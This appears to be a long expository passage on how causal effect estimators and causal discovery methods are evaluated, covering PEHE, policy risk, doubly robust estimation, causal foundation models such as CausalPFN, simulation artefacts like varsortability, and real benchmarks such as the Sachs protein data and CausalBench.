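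For choosing an experiment, it is better to score the whole equivalence class, because its undirected edges show which causal directions are still unknown. Given X–Y–Z, a researcher should intervene on Y. In the chain only Z would respond, in the fork both X and Z would, and in the reversed chain only X would. Intervening on X could not distinguish the fork from the reversed chain, because Y and Z would not respond in either graph. A researcher given only the fork would not see that an experiment was needed, so an algorithm that returned only the fork should score worse than one that returned the class. The adjustment distance between classes meets this requirement, because it is 6 for the fork read as a definite graph and 0 for the class.

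## Scoring an estimated causal effect

A correct causal graph shows which variables to adjust for, but a researcher still has to estimate the size of the effect. Checking that estimate is harder than checking a prediction. A hospital that predicts recovery can wait and see who recovers. If it estimates that a drug will raise a patient's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, it can't confirm this by observing the patient, because it can't see the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

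A researcher can still measure how well a model predicts outcomes, but a model can score well on this and still estimate effects badly. Suppose a model of the hospital described earlier predicts recovery from severity alone, so it estimates a treatment effect of zero for everyone. Its mean squared error is 0.198, only 2% higher than the best possible model's 0.194, even though treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points for mild patients and 20 for severe ones.

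### Average and individual error

When the true effects are known, usually because someone simulated them, there are two common scores. The error in the average treatment effect is the distance between the estimated and the true average, often divided by the true average. Precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects (PEHE) is the root mean squared error of the individual estimates:

PEHE = √( (1/n) Σᵢ (τ̂ᵢ − τᵢ)² )

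Here τᵢ is the true effect for person i and τ̂ᵢ is the estimate. Lower values are better, despite the name. Some papers, including the survey *Evaluation Methods and Measures for Causal Learning Algorithms* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2022), leave out the square root, so published figures are not always comparable.

Suppose a treatment has an effect of +2 on one person and −2 on another. The table shows scores for three models, assuming that a doctor treats anyone with a predicted effect above zero.

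| Predicted effects | Error in the average effect | PEHE | Who gets the treatment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 | Nobody | 0 |
| +5 and −5 | 0 | 3 | The first person | +1 |
| +5 and +1 | 3 | 3 | Both | 0 |

The model that predicts 0 for both people gets the average effect exactly right, but it gives no reason to treat the person whom the treatment helps rather than the person whom it harms. PEHE counts the model's error for each person, but still gives it a better score than the model that leads to the right decision.

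*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) splits the squared PEHE into the squared error in the average effect and a remainder, which measures errors in how the effect varies between people. If the true effects for two people are +2 and −2, predicting 0 for both gives a squared PEHE of 4, all of it in the remainder. Predicting +5 and +1 gives 9, all of it from the error in the average, and subtracting 3 from both predictions would correct them.

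PEHE also depends on which effect counts as the true one. Cheng and colleagues' formula uses each person's own effect, while most benchmarks use the average effect among people with the same recorded features. If the two people in the example had identical records, a model would have to predict the same effect for both. Predicting 0 for both would then give a PEHE of 2 with individual effects and 0 with average effects.

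### Scoring decisions

Policy risk scores the decisions directly. It is 1 minus the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, if everyone got the treatment the model recommends. A randomised trial is enough to estimate it, because some participants happen to get the recommended treatment, and their outcomes can be used to estimate everyone else's. In the hospital, treating only severe patients would give a recovery rate of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%, so its risk is 0.35. Treating everyone has a risk of 0.30 and treating no one 0.45. Applied to the hospital's ordinary records, the same calculation would use the raw recovery rates and give 0.42 for treating everyone and 0.30 for treating no one, so it would favour treating no one, which is actually the worst policy.

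If the budget covers only some people, the order of the predictions matters more than their size. A Qini curve ranks people by predicted effect and plots the gain from treating the top 10%, 20% and so on. Suppose a shop randomly emails half of its customers. Among the top 1,000 in a model's ranking, 60 of the 500 who got the email visit the shop, compared with 40 of the 500 who didn't, so the gain at that point is 20 visits. The area under the curve is the Qini score. Adding 10 to every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so a model that ranks customers perfectly can still predict effects that are too high and recommend emails that lose money.

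### Where the true effects come from

A randomized trial can provide the true average effect for scoring an estimate made without the trial's control group. The economist Robert LaLonde ran this kind of test in 1986 using the National Supported Work program, which had randomly offered job training to disadvantaged workers. He replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys, the PSID and the CPS, and found that standard econometric methods often failed to reproduce the trial's result.

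The comparison uses real outcomes, but it gives only one average effect, with its own sampling error, and no individual effects. The survey members were also much better off than the trainees, so few of them were comparable. When an estimate doesn't match the average effect, a researcher can't tell whether the method failed or the surveys left out a confounder.

Many recent papers use a semi-synthetic version from RealCause, which fits a generative model to the trainees and survey members and simulates new outcomes. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell point out in *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) that these outcomes depend only on recorded features and treatment, so there is no hidden confounding. The benchmark therefore no longer tests one of the main possible sources of error in 1986. Its effects are also implausibly large. On the PSID version, one model missed the average effect by about $14,600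 in Jung and colleagues' tests, and the same model's error was 95% of the true effect in Stith and colleagues' tests. These figures imply a true effect of about $15,000 in size, while LaLonde's trial found an effect of less than $2,000.

The most common semi-synthetic benchmark comes from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a trial of childcare and home visits for premature babies. In 2011 the statistician Jennifer Hill removed the treated children of non-white mothers, which broke the randomisation, and simulated the outcomes. The dataset has only 747 children, and a researcher chose its outcome formulas. Removing that group also left part of the population with no treated examples. Schulman, Bynum and Wald (2026) note in *Unit-Level Aggregation Breaks Coverage in Causal Foundation Models* that this lack of overlap may cause some of the error on IHDP. ACIC 2016, from a data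 analysis competition, has 4,802 real mother-child pairs and many different simulated treatment and outcome rules, though some of these also have limited overlap.

Jung and colleagues also test models on real outcomes for which the treatment's true effect is certain. In three randomised trials, they have each model estimate the effect of the treatment on something measured before it began, such as earlier earnings, so the true effect must be zero for everyone. This test detects models that estimate an effect where none exists, but a model that always predicts zero would get a perfect score. CausalFM, which missed 95% of the LaLonde effect, came first or second in all three trials.

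### Where prediction enters an effect estimate

Most estimators of an average effect use machine learning for one or both of two prediction tasks. An outcome model predicts the result with and without treatment from a person's features. A propensity model predicts the probability that the person gets the treatment. The adjustment formula needs only the outcome model, and inverse weighting needs only the propensity model. Doubly robust estimation combines them. The estimated recovery rate if everyone gets the drug is the average over all patients of

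m + (T/e) × (R − m)

where m is the predicted recovery rate with the drug, e is the predicted probability of getting the drug, T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and R is 1 for patients who recover. The second term corrects the outcome model using its own errors on treated patients.

Suppose the hospital's outcome model ignores severity and predicts 58% recovery for everyone, but the propensities of 20% for mild patients and 80% for severe patients are right. Of the 100 treated mild patients, 90 recover, which is 32 more than predicted. Each of these patients has a weight of 5, so this adds 160 recoveries. Of the 400 treated severe patients, 200 recover, which is 32 fewer than predicted. Each has a weight of 1.25, so this subtracts 40. The net correction is 120 recoveries per 1,000 patients, or 12 points, which raises the estimate from 58% to the correct 70%. If instead the outcome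 model is right and the propensity is a wrong 50% for everyone, the correction is zero and the estimate is again 70%. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 58%.

The remaining error is roughly the product of the two models' errors, so it can be small even if neither model is very accurate. If each model's error shrinks like n^−0.3 as the sample grows, the product shrinks like n^−0.6, which is faster than the sampling error shrinks (n^−0.5).

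Double machine learning combines this kind of correction with cross-fitting, in which a researcher splits the data into parts and makes the predictions for each part with models fitted on the others. Without cross-fitting, a flexible model may memorise who got the treatment and predict propensities close to 0 or 1, which makes the weights meaningless.

### Does better prediction improve the estimate?

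Prediction is only one part of estimating an effect, so a better predictor need not give a better effect estimate. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tabular foundation models, mainly TabPFN. Developers train these neural networks once on many synthetic tables, and the networks can then predict missing labels in a new table without further training.

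Weckstein and colleagues first simulated data with four confounders and a true effect of 6 for everyone. In the simple scenario, ordinary regression has the right form. In the complex one, the models receive only nonlinear transformations of the confounders, which still contain all the information needed for adjustment but make the relationships much harder to learn. The comparison methods included regression, random forests and three ensembles that combine several kinds of model. Two of the ensembles had performed best in earlier studies of the same simulation.

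The table gives results for 1,200 people, averaged over 200 datasets, using a doubly robust estimator with cross-fitting. Bias is a percentage of the true effect, and coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true effect.

| Prediction model | Bias, simple | Coverage, simple | Bias, complex | Coverage, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.9% | 98% | 6.0% | 93% |
| Mitra (another tabular foundation model) | 1.1% | 96% | 3.2% | 94% |
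| Ensemble of flexible models | 1.2% | 95% | 12.2% | 69% |
| Ensemble of simpler models | 0.8% | 95% | 17.9% | 42% |
| Random forest | 8.6% | 84% | 18.9% | 47% |
| Linear and logistic regression | 0.9% | 96% | 30.2% | 5% |

With 5,000 people, TabPFN's bias in the complex scenario fell below 2%, compared with 8–10% for the ensembles. The other methods' coverage tended to worsen as the sample grew, because their confidence intervals narrowed faster than their bias shrank.

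In a second simulation, Weckstein and colleagues generated 2,200 datasets from the ACIC 2016 covariates. TabPFN had an average bias of 0.8%, half that of the next best method, and the lowest root mean squared error for the average effect in all 35 settings with full overlap.

So in these settings, the models known for better prediction gave better causal estimates. But high accuracy on the data used for fitting can harm the effect estimate, because estimating the effect requires each person's true probability of treatment rather than a correct guess about who was treated. Without cross-fitting, TabPFN separated treated from untreated people almost perfectly in the second simulation, even though treatment was largely unpredictable. Its estimated propensities were further from the true ones than any other method's, and coverage for one doubly robust estimator fell to 58%.

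An estimator's bias and coverage also depend on how it uses the predictions. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Mourao, Hajage and colleagues, 2026) tested an older version of TabPFN as a single outcome model, without a doubly robust correction. In simulations with 200 patients and a true effect of −6.2 percentage points, its estimates were too high by 4.3 points on average, against 0.5 for logistic regression. The mean squared errors were almost identical because TabPFN's estimates had lower variance. Accepting more bias for less variance is often reasonable in prediction, but here it made the confidence intervals unreliable, with 84% coverage. Using the same TabPFN to estimate propensities for inverse weighting reduced the bias to 0.4 points and raised coverage to 94%.

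In all of these simulations, the data include every confounder, so they test whether better prediction improves estimates of an effect that is already identified. They can't show that better prediction would help when a confounder is missing.

### Causal foundation models

A causal foundation model estimates effects directly, without separate outcome and propensity models. Developers generate many structural causal models, simulate an observational dataset from each, and compute the true effects by intervening in the simulation. They then train a network to predict those effects from the observational data alone. The network needs no further training to estimate effects in a new dataset.

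The choice of simulated training systems acts as the causal assumption. In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) generate only systems in which treatment depends on recorded features and chance, so there are no hidden confounders. They proved that the estimates converge to the truth only if the training systems exclude cases where the same data are compatible with different effects. *Do-PFN* (2025) includes such cases in training to make the model less certain when an effect can't be determined. CausalFM has separate versions for different sets of assumptions.

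A model trained this way can't check whether its assumptions hold in a new dataset. If the hospital had recorded severity a week after treatment, the same table would mean that the drug does harm. CausalPFN has learned to adjust for every recorded feature, so it should still estimate a benefit of about 15 points.

Balazadeh and colleagues tested CausalPFN on 310 datasets from IHDP, ACIC 2016 and the RealCause version of LaLonde. It had the best average rank on PEHE among 12 methods, at 2.3. The runner-up, which fits separate outcome models for treated and untreated people, had an average rank of 3.6. CausalPFN also had the highest average Qini score, by a small margin, on samples from several large marketing trials, but it performed worse on the full datasets.

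Later comparisons are less favourable. Stith and colleagues, one of whom helped to develop CausalPFN, gave the traditional methods much more tuning on the LaLonde data. The method with separate outcome models then had a slightly better average rank than CausalPFN, 1.4 against 1.75, but took half an hour instead of 18 seconds. Do-PFN and CausalFM shrank their estimates of the average effect toward zero and so missed about 90% of it. In Jung and colleagues' tests on ACIC 2016, CausalPFN's mean squared PEHE was 3.24, against 1.11 for an ordinary estimator that used TabPFN for its predictions, though no method was best on every dataset.

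Jung and colleagues also changed the simulated systems to test whether the estimates tracked the true effect. CausalPFN's estimates often changed when they reversed the direction of the confounding without changing the true effect. When they doubled the true effect, Do-PFN's estimates tracked the change poorly. Estimators that combined TabPFN with an explicit adjustment formula generally did better on both tests.

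Schulman and colleagues found that CausalPFN's 95% intervals for the average effect contained the true value in only 8 of 40 ACIC 2016 datasets. CausalPFN estimates an effect and its uncertainty for each person, then averages them as if the errors were independent. But a model that is wrong about the underlying system tends to make similar errors for everyone, and averaging doesn't remove those.

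A correlation of only 0.02 between people's errors is enough to cause this. With k people, it multiplies the variance of the average error by

1 + (k − 1) × 0.02

which is about 97 for all 4,802 people. The individual intervals were somewhat too wide, which offsets part of the problem, but the interval for the average was still nearly eight times too narrow. The formula predicts coverage of 20%, which is what Schulman and colleagues observed. Adding a component that predicts the average for a whole group raised coverage to about 90% across six benchmarks, compared with 53% for CausalPFN's own intervals.

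More data won't necessarily correct the estimates either. Stith and colleagues report that *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) found that some of these models are biased by their training systems, possibly because those systems contain too little confounding.

### Choosing an estimator when the truth is unknown

Benchmark rankings don't reliably predict which method will work best on a new dataset. When Jung and colleagues used TabPFN for all the predictions, the best way to turn them into effect estimates still differed between ACIC 2016, LaLonde and the zero-effect trials. Outcome prediction error is also a poor basis for choosing a method, as the example of the model that ignored treatment shows. Another common check is whether weighting makes the treated and untreated groups similar on their recorded features. In Weckstein and colleagues'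 complex scenario, logistic regression balanced those features well but gave a badly biased estimate because the groups still differed on the underlying confounders.

A more direct approach computes a noisy estimate of each person's effect. Subtracting the doubly robust formula's term for no treatment from its term for treatment gives each person a score. Among people with the same features, the average of these scores is the true average effect. A researcher can compute the scores on held-out data and choose the candidate whose predictions are closest to them.

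Suppose a trial assigns treatment by coin toss to many people like the two in the earlier example. Each person's outcome is 0 if they are untreated and equals their treatment effect if they are treated. If the outcome model always predicts 0, the score is twice the outcome for treated people and minus twice the outcome for untreated people. People with an effect of +2 therefore score 4 if treated and 0 if not, and people with an effect of −2 score −4 if treated and 0 if not.

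| Predicted effects | Mean squared distance from the scores | Squared PEHE |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 (the truth) | 4 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 8 | 4 |
| +5 and −5 | 13 | 9 |

The distances exceed the squared PEHE by the same amount in every row, so they rank the candidates correctly without anyone observing an individual effect. That amount comes from noise and is unknown outside a simulation, so the PEHE can't be calculated from the distances. With small samples, the noise can also hide differences between candidates. In observational data, the accuracy of the distances depends on the accuracy of the outcome and propensity models used to compute them, and a hidden confounder distorts the distances too.

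### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

When Jung and colleagues removed a confounder from their synthetic data and from IHDP, the errors of most models rose sharply. In a real study, nobody would see this increase in error. Researchers therefore use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much an estimate would change if there were a hidden confounder of a given strength.

Suppose the hospital didn't record frailty, which lowers the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points. If frailty is 50 percentage points more common among untreated patients than among treated patients of the same severity, it lowers the untreated group's recovery rate by 0.5 × 30 = 15 points. That would account for the drug's entire estimated benefit. If the difference in frailty were only 10 percentage points, the drug's benefit would still be 12 points. A doctor who thinks a 50-point difference is implausible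 can conclude that the drug probably helps.

Without any limit on hidden confounding, the data constrain the drug's effect only loosely. Of the 1,000 patients, 290 got the drug and recovered, and nobody knows how the 500 untreated patients would have responded to it. Treating everyone could therefore produce a recovery rate anywhere from 29% to 79%. By the same reasoning, treating no one could produce a rate from 35% to 85%, so the drug's effect lies between −56 and +44 points. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind. For a yes-or-no outcome, they are always 100 points wide and include zero.

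A common compromise is to assume a limit on how much a hidden factor can affect who gets treated. For example, a researcher may assume that if two patients have the same records, one has at most twice the other's odds of getting the drug. This gives a narrower range of possible effects. The researcher can then relax the limit until the range includes zero, and report how strong the confounding would have to be for that to happen.

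Prediction models also help estimate these ranges. In Jung and colleagues' tests, estimators based on TabPFN located the ends of the ranges most accurately. According to Stith and colleagues, *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) goes further by using a pre-trained network that outputs the bounds directly. The user still has to decide how much hidden confounding is plausible, which requires knowing how the doctors chose their patients.

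## Simulated and real benchmarks for causal methods

Researchers need the true graph to score a learned one, but it is rarely available outside a laboratory. Establishing it for a hospital would require experiments on every variable, including some, like age, that nobody can set. Simulation avoids this problem because whoever writes the equations knows the graph. Most tests of causal discovery therefore use simulated data, and their results depend on details that the theory doesn't specify and the programmer has to choose.

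A typical simulator works in four steps:

1. Put the variables in a random order, and add each possible arrow from an earlier variable to a later one with the same probability. The result is an Erdős–Rényi graph.
2. Draw a weight for each arrow, for example between 0.5 and 2 in size, with a random sign.
3. Draw a noise level for each variable.
4. Compute each variable as the weighted sum of its causal parents plus noise.

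If the noise is normally distributed and its level differs between variables by unknown amounts, a method can in theory find only the Markov equivalence class. In practice, data from such simulators often also reveal the direction of the arrows.

### Variance as a clue

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that variance tends to grow along the causal order in common simulations. Take the chain A→B→C with all weights and noise variances equal to 1:

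A = N₁
B = A + N₂
C = B + N₃

The variances of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, because each variable contains the noise of those before it plus its own. Sorting by variance gives the order A, B, C. Regressing each variable on those before it then gives B a weight of 1 on A, and C a weight of 1 on B and 0 on A. These weights match the true graph, A → B → C, even though the fork and the reversed chain imply the same independences.

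Varsortability measures how well sorting variables by variance recovers their causal order. It is the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting as half. At 1, sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and at 0.5 it is no better than guessing. In the linear simulations of Reisach and colleagues, which used weights between 0.5 and 2, varsortability averaged above 0.94.

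A baseline that sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each on the ones before it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent methods that search for a graph by gradient descent. Rescaling every variable to a variance of 1 made NOTEARS do far worse and left the baseline sorting the variables in random order.

NOTEARS looks for the graph with the smallest total squared error, which depends on the units of measurement. With only A and B, the arrow A→B leaves an error of 1 in A and 1 in B, for a total of 2. The arrow B→A leaves 2 in B and 0.5 in A, for a total of 2.5, so NOTEARS picks the correct arrow, A→B. Recording A in units a tenth of the size multiplies its values by 10 and its variance by 100. The totals are then 101 for A→B and 52 for B→A, so NOTEARS picks the wrong arrow.

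Yi and colleagues later compared twelve methods under eight kinds of violated assumption, on more than 2,400 simulated datasets. They found that gradient-based methods were robust in every scenario except rescaling. But the linear simulations also used weights between 0.5 and 2, so the variance pattern probably survived in most of the other scenarios and may explain much of the apparent robustness.

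### What rescaling leaves behind

Rescaling removes the differences in variance but does not change the correlations between variables. In the chain, the correlation is 0.71 between A and B and 0.82 between B and C. Correlations tend to rise along a simulated chain because each variable inherits more variation than the one before it, while the added noise stays about the same size.

Reisach and colleagues therefore tried guessing that a chain runs in the direction of rising correlations. With weights between 0.5 and 2, this was right for 73% of rescaled three-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains. With weights between 0.1 and 0.9, it was right for only about 56% of chains of either length. The guess relies on how the simulator draws its weights, because the reversed chain C→B→A produces exactly the same correlations if its weights are 1.41 and 0.58 instead of 1 and 1.

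Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, found a more general version of this pattern. The share of each variable's variance that comes from its causes is 0 for A, 1/2 for B and 2/3 for C. Calculating this share requires knowing the graph, so they instead use R², the share of a variable's variance explained by regressing it on all the others. R² does not depend on units. R²-sortability is the share of directed paths along which R² rises, again counting ties as half.

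R² is an imperfect substitute because a variable's effects, as well as its causes, help to predict it. In the three-variable chain, R² is 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.67 for C, so sorting by R² puts B and C in the wrong order. In a chain of ten such variables, only the last one is out of place, and R²-sortability is 0.9.

The strength of the pattern depends largely on the weights. If the logarithm of their absolute value is positive on average, as it is for weights drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2, R² approaches 1 toward the end of a long chain. Rescaling then shrinks the noise in late variables to almost nothing, so their causes nearly determine them. In rescaled simulations with 20 variables and 40 arrows, a baseline that sorted variables by R² beat the PC algorithm when R²-sortability was close to 1. It also matched or beat a fast version of greedy equivalence search.

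### The shape of the graph as a clue

Several groups have since built simulators meant to suppress both patterns, but Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, found that the shape of the random graphs can still reveal the causal order.

The number of "relatives" a variable has can help indicate causal order. A variable's relatives are the variable itself, its direct and indirect causes, and everything that any of these affects. They include all the relatives of its causes, so an effect never has fewer relatives than its cause. In the collider X→Y←Z, X and Z each have two relatives and Y has three, which identifies Y as the effect. In a chain, all variables are relatives of one another, so the count doesn't indicate their order. Under faithfulness, relatives are statistically dependent, so a researcher can estimate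 a variable's count from the number of variables that correlate with it.

Sorting by this estimate and then regressing recovered graphs very accurately when they had 30 variables and one or two arrows per variable, a common choice in published tests. In moderately sparse graphs, this method matched or beat the R² baseline on data from all three new simulators tested.

Some real systems may have the same property. The share of arrows along which the count rises, with ties counted as half, was 0.96 for a model of a production line with 98 variables but 0.5 for a well-known protein network. A benchmark made only of random graphs from the usual range would represent the production line much better than the protein network.

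Reisach and colleagues also proved that if the count rises along every arrow, the equivalence class contains only the true graph. A method designed to recover only the class can then find the direction of every arrow.

### Winning with the wrong assumptions

Kugler and colleagues' comparison of FLOP with DirectLiNGAM, mentioned earlier, shows how much this can matter. FLOP looks for the equivalence class that best balances fit and simplicity, and its developers introduced it for normally distributed noise. DirectLiNGAM looks for the exact graph and requires non-normal noise. The simulations had 1,000 samples, linear effects and non-normal noise, so all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions held.

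FLOP still had a better structural Hamming distance than DirectLiNGAM on random graphs with 50 variables and an average of four causal parents each. Picking a graph at random from FLOP's small equivalence class introduced fewer errors than DirectLiNGAM made when estimating the graph from 1,000 samples.

On chains, where DirectLiNGAM won, FLOP had to guess which of the 50 variables was the starting point. Guessing uniformly at random would reverse about 17 of the 49 arrows on average.

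Kugler and colleagues then changed other settings to see where each method would break:

| Change to the simulation | FLOP | DirectLiNGAM |
|---|---|---|
| More arrows per variable | Deteriorates quickly | Fairly stable |
| Noise closer to a normal distribution | Stable | Fails |
| Larger weights, on chains | Stable | Stable |

In very dense graphs, a better search would not have helped FLOP, because some wrong graphs scored better than the true one. Sorting variables by variance worked better when the weights were larger. On random graphs with an average of eight parents per variable, FLOP did best on structural Hamming distance, while DirectLiNGAM did best on ancestor adjustment distance.

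A published ranking may therefore mostly reflect the simulator's settings. If Kugler and colleagues had tested only random graphs, FLOP would have looked like the better method for finding the direction of arrows, even though it cannot choose between the members of a class.

### Can simulators avoid giving clues?

Kugler and colleagues conjecture that benchmark artefacts "cannot be eliminated, only relocated". The history so far fits this, since removing the variance pattern left the R² pattern, and simulators built to remove both left the pattern in relatives. Kugler and colleagues also examined a simulator that rescales each variable as it generates the data. The rescaling effectively shrinks the weights, so some real dependences become too weak to detect reliably, and FLOP did slightly worse.

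But it is possible to remove individual patterns. Reisach and colleagues proved in 2026 that one way of building graphs makes the count of relatives uninformative. It starts with a set of variables in which any variable that affects another is also affected by it, directly or indirectly, and each variable affects its own next value. It then copies the variables over many time steps, with arrows running only from one step to the next. After a few steps, all connected variables have the same number of relatives. The variance pattern can still return, because a variable's variance grows if it keeps its full previous value and gains fresh noise at each step.

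In a narrow enough setting, a simulator can generate data with no clue to causal direction. Suppose three normally distributed variables have a variance of 1, and X and Z each have a correlation of 0.7 with Y and are independent given Y. The chain, the fork and the reversed chain can all produce exactly this distribution. If the simulator picks one of the three at random, no method can identify it more than a third of the time.

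The conjecture is therefore too strong if it means that clues to direction must always remain. It is more convincing as a claim that no benchmark is neutral between methods. Any method that returns the right class gets a perfect score on the three-variable test, but DirectLiNGAM cannot succeed because the noise is normal. With non-normal noise, it could find the direction. The designer of a simulated benchmark has to choose the noise, and that choice affects which method looks best.

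Kugler and colleagues also question whether a regularity like varsortability is always an artefact. Some real data may have it, and a method could then legitimately use it, just as DirectLiNGAM uses non-normal noise. They recommend stating such choices as assumptions and varying them gradually until each method fails. A user who knows the application could then check which tested conditions resemble it.

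### The dispute over synthetic experiments

Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019) drew a different conclusion from the weaknesses of simulation. In *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, they argued that researchers should score methods by how well they answer causal questions, using data from real systems.

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recount two of the objections to synthetic data. The first is that researchers usually design simulations to test their own methods and may unintentionally favour those methods. The second is that a simulation can contain only features that somebody knows how to model, so it omits any that nobody has thought of.

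Poinsot and colleagues accept both objections but argue that synthetic experiments are indispensable. Real data with a known causal answer are scarce because trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and the available datasets come from a handful of fields. No real dataset can confirm an individual counterfactual. A simulation also lets a researcher break one assumption at a time and observe the result. In their view, the problem is how researchers use synthetic data. Most test a method only where all its assumptions hold, often with a fixed graph and a fixed amount of confounding.

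Poinsot and colleagues found serious problems with RealCause, the generator of semi-synthetic data behind the version of the LaLonde benchmark described earlier. They fitted it to the infant health data (IHDP), for which the true average effect was 4.02, and reproduced the error of 0.17 reported in the original RealCause paper. But when they repeated the fit with 20 random seeds, the average error was 0.38 and the largest 1.77. With one seed and 100 versions of the dataset, the average error was 0.95 and the largest 9.45. An estimation method could also rank first with one seed and near the bottom with another.

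Even a small design choice can change how a benchmark ranks methods. Poinsot and colleagues cite work by Curth and others, who made the treatment effect in IHDP linear by changing the formulas for the simulated outcomes. The order of the methods changed substantially, even though the children's recorded characteristics stayed the same.

Synthetic tests are better at exposing failures than at predicting success. If a method fails on simulated data that meet all its assumptions, we have little reason to trust it on a hospital's records. Success shows only that the method works under the simulated conditions, not that the hospital's records meet them. Gentzel and colleagues are therefore right that synthetic success is not enough. But real data alone can rarely show why a method failed, as the LaLonde comparison illustrated.

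The dispute is more pressing now that some methods learn causal discovery from simulations. In *TabCausal*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a network on many simulated datasets to output the graph for a new one, and warn that it can learn shortcuts from a narrow simulator. They vary the types of graph, equation, noise and intervention during training. They also built a test of 100 scenarios from 10 domains, for which a language model proposed named variables and arrows under rules written by people.

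With observational data only, the average F1 score on this test was 0.70 for greedy equivalence search and 0.65 for PC. NOTEARS scored 0.20, no better than regressing the variables in a random order (0.21). This would be expected if the early success of NOTEARS depended on the variance pattern, although other features of the scenarios may also have lowered its score. The named variables make failures easier to interpret, but the data still come from program-generated equations.

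### The Sachs protein data

The most widely used test of causal discovery on real data comes from a 2005 study by Karen Sachs and colleagues, who measured 11 signalling molecules in single human immune cells. The observational part of the dataset covers 853 cells. In other parts, the researchers used chemicals to perturb particular molecules. The reference graph, a consensus among biologists, has 17 arrows.

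Variance provides little information about the causal order here. Varsortability is 0.57, close to the 0.5 of a random order, although R²-sortability is 0.82. In the 2023 tests by Reisach and colleagues, the methods differed much less in performance than in simulations, and none did especially well.

*PACER* (Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results. Its method, also called PACER, learns probabilities for the order of the variables and for each arrow, so it considers only graphs without cycles. CAM also finds an order and then selects arrows, and GIES extends greedy equivalence search to interventional data. The table also includes the 2023 study's scores for an empty graph.

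| Method | Data | Correct arrows | F1 | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | None | 0 of 0 | 0 | 17 | 53 |
| NOTEARS | Observational | 2 of 6 | 0.17 | 16 | 57 |
| Greedy equivalence search | Observational | 6 of 38 | 0.22 | 31 | 51 |
| PACER | Observational | 9 of 25 | 0.43 | 21 | 42 |
| GIES | With interventions | 10 of 58 | 0.27 | 38 | 34 |
| CAM | With interventions | 12 of 46 | 0.38 | 35 | 20 |
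| PACER | With interventions | 10 of 24 | 0.49 | 19 | 31 |

NOTEARS has the best SHD in the table, but it beats the empty graph by only one edge and has just two correct arrows. Interventions clearly help predict effects, and CAM gets 90 of the 110 ordered pairs right. Even so, more than half of the arrows PACER draws from the interventional data are missing from the reference graph.

Some of those arrows may be real. Viñas Torné and colleagues call the consensus network an imperfect reference. PACER draws an arrow from the proteins RAF to ERK, which counts as an error, but other studies suggest direct feedback between the two. If the feedback is real, no graph without cycles can describe the system fully. The network is also so small that a single correct arrow changes recall by 6 percentage points. It has been in use for two decades, so researchers know the expected answer when they design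 and tune a new method.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable. In the 2023 study, a fast version of greedy equivalence search had an average SHD of 12.8 on resampled observational data, compared with 31 for greedy equivalence search in the table. Part of the gap probably comes from the 2023 study's scoring, which gave undirected edges their correct direction wherever possible.

### CausalBench and gene perturbations

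Biologists can now switch off or weaken individual genes in large numbers of cells and measure how the activity of other genes changes. CausalBench, a suite by Chevalley and colleagues, uses data from such experiments on two human cell lines, RPE1 and K562. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these genes, so the suite scores a learned graph against the measured effects of the interventions. An unrelated set of causal questions for language models is also called CausalBench.

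The mean Wasserstein distance evaluates the arrows a method draws. For an arrow from gene A to gene B, it compares B's activity in cells where the experimenters perturbed A with B's activity in unperturbed cells. The distance is the average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other, so a higher score means the predicted effects are stronger. The false omission rate is the share of omitted arrows for which the intervention has a detectable effect, so lower is better.

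The two scores trade off, because a method can raise the first by drawing only a few arrows it is sure of and lower the second by drawing many. Neither score distinguishes direct from indirect effects. If A affects C only through B, perturbing A still shifts C, so an unnecessary arrow A→C counts in the method's favour.

Viñas Torné and colleagues ran a range of methods on both cell lines in 2026:

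| Method | Wasserstein, RPE1 | False omissions, RPE1 | Wasserstein, K562 | False omissions, K562 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACER (linear, with biological constraints) | 0.213 | 14.8% | 0.183 | 19.0% |
| DCDI-G | 0.194 | 14.2% | 0.183 | 18.4% |
| SDCD | 0.126 | 15.4% | 0.186 | 19.2% |
| NOTEARS (linear) | 0.164 | 15.4% | 0.164 | 19.2% |
| Greedy equivalence search | 0.145 | 15.4% | 0.163 | 19.2% |
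| GIES | 0.144 | 15.2% | 0.152 | 18.4% |
| Sort and regress | 0.157 | 11.0% | 0.161 | 17.2% |

PACER, DCDI-G and SDCD, which are gradient-based methods that use interventional data, lead on the Wasserstein distance, although SDCD leads only in K562. The sort-and-regress baseline has the lowest false omission rate in both cell lines and takes only a few minutes. The scores alone can't show whether variance carries some causal information in these cells or the baseline simply draws more arrows.

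Access to interventions gave GIES no clear advantage over greedy equivalence search, which uses only observational data. In the scenarios of Li and colleagues, by contrast, interventions raised its F1 score from 0.70 to 0.88. Both methods are too slow for the full set of genes, so CausalBench runs them on groups of 30 and merges the results. This may be one reason for the difference, because a gene outside a group can act as a hidden confounder of two genes inside it.

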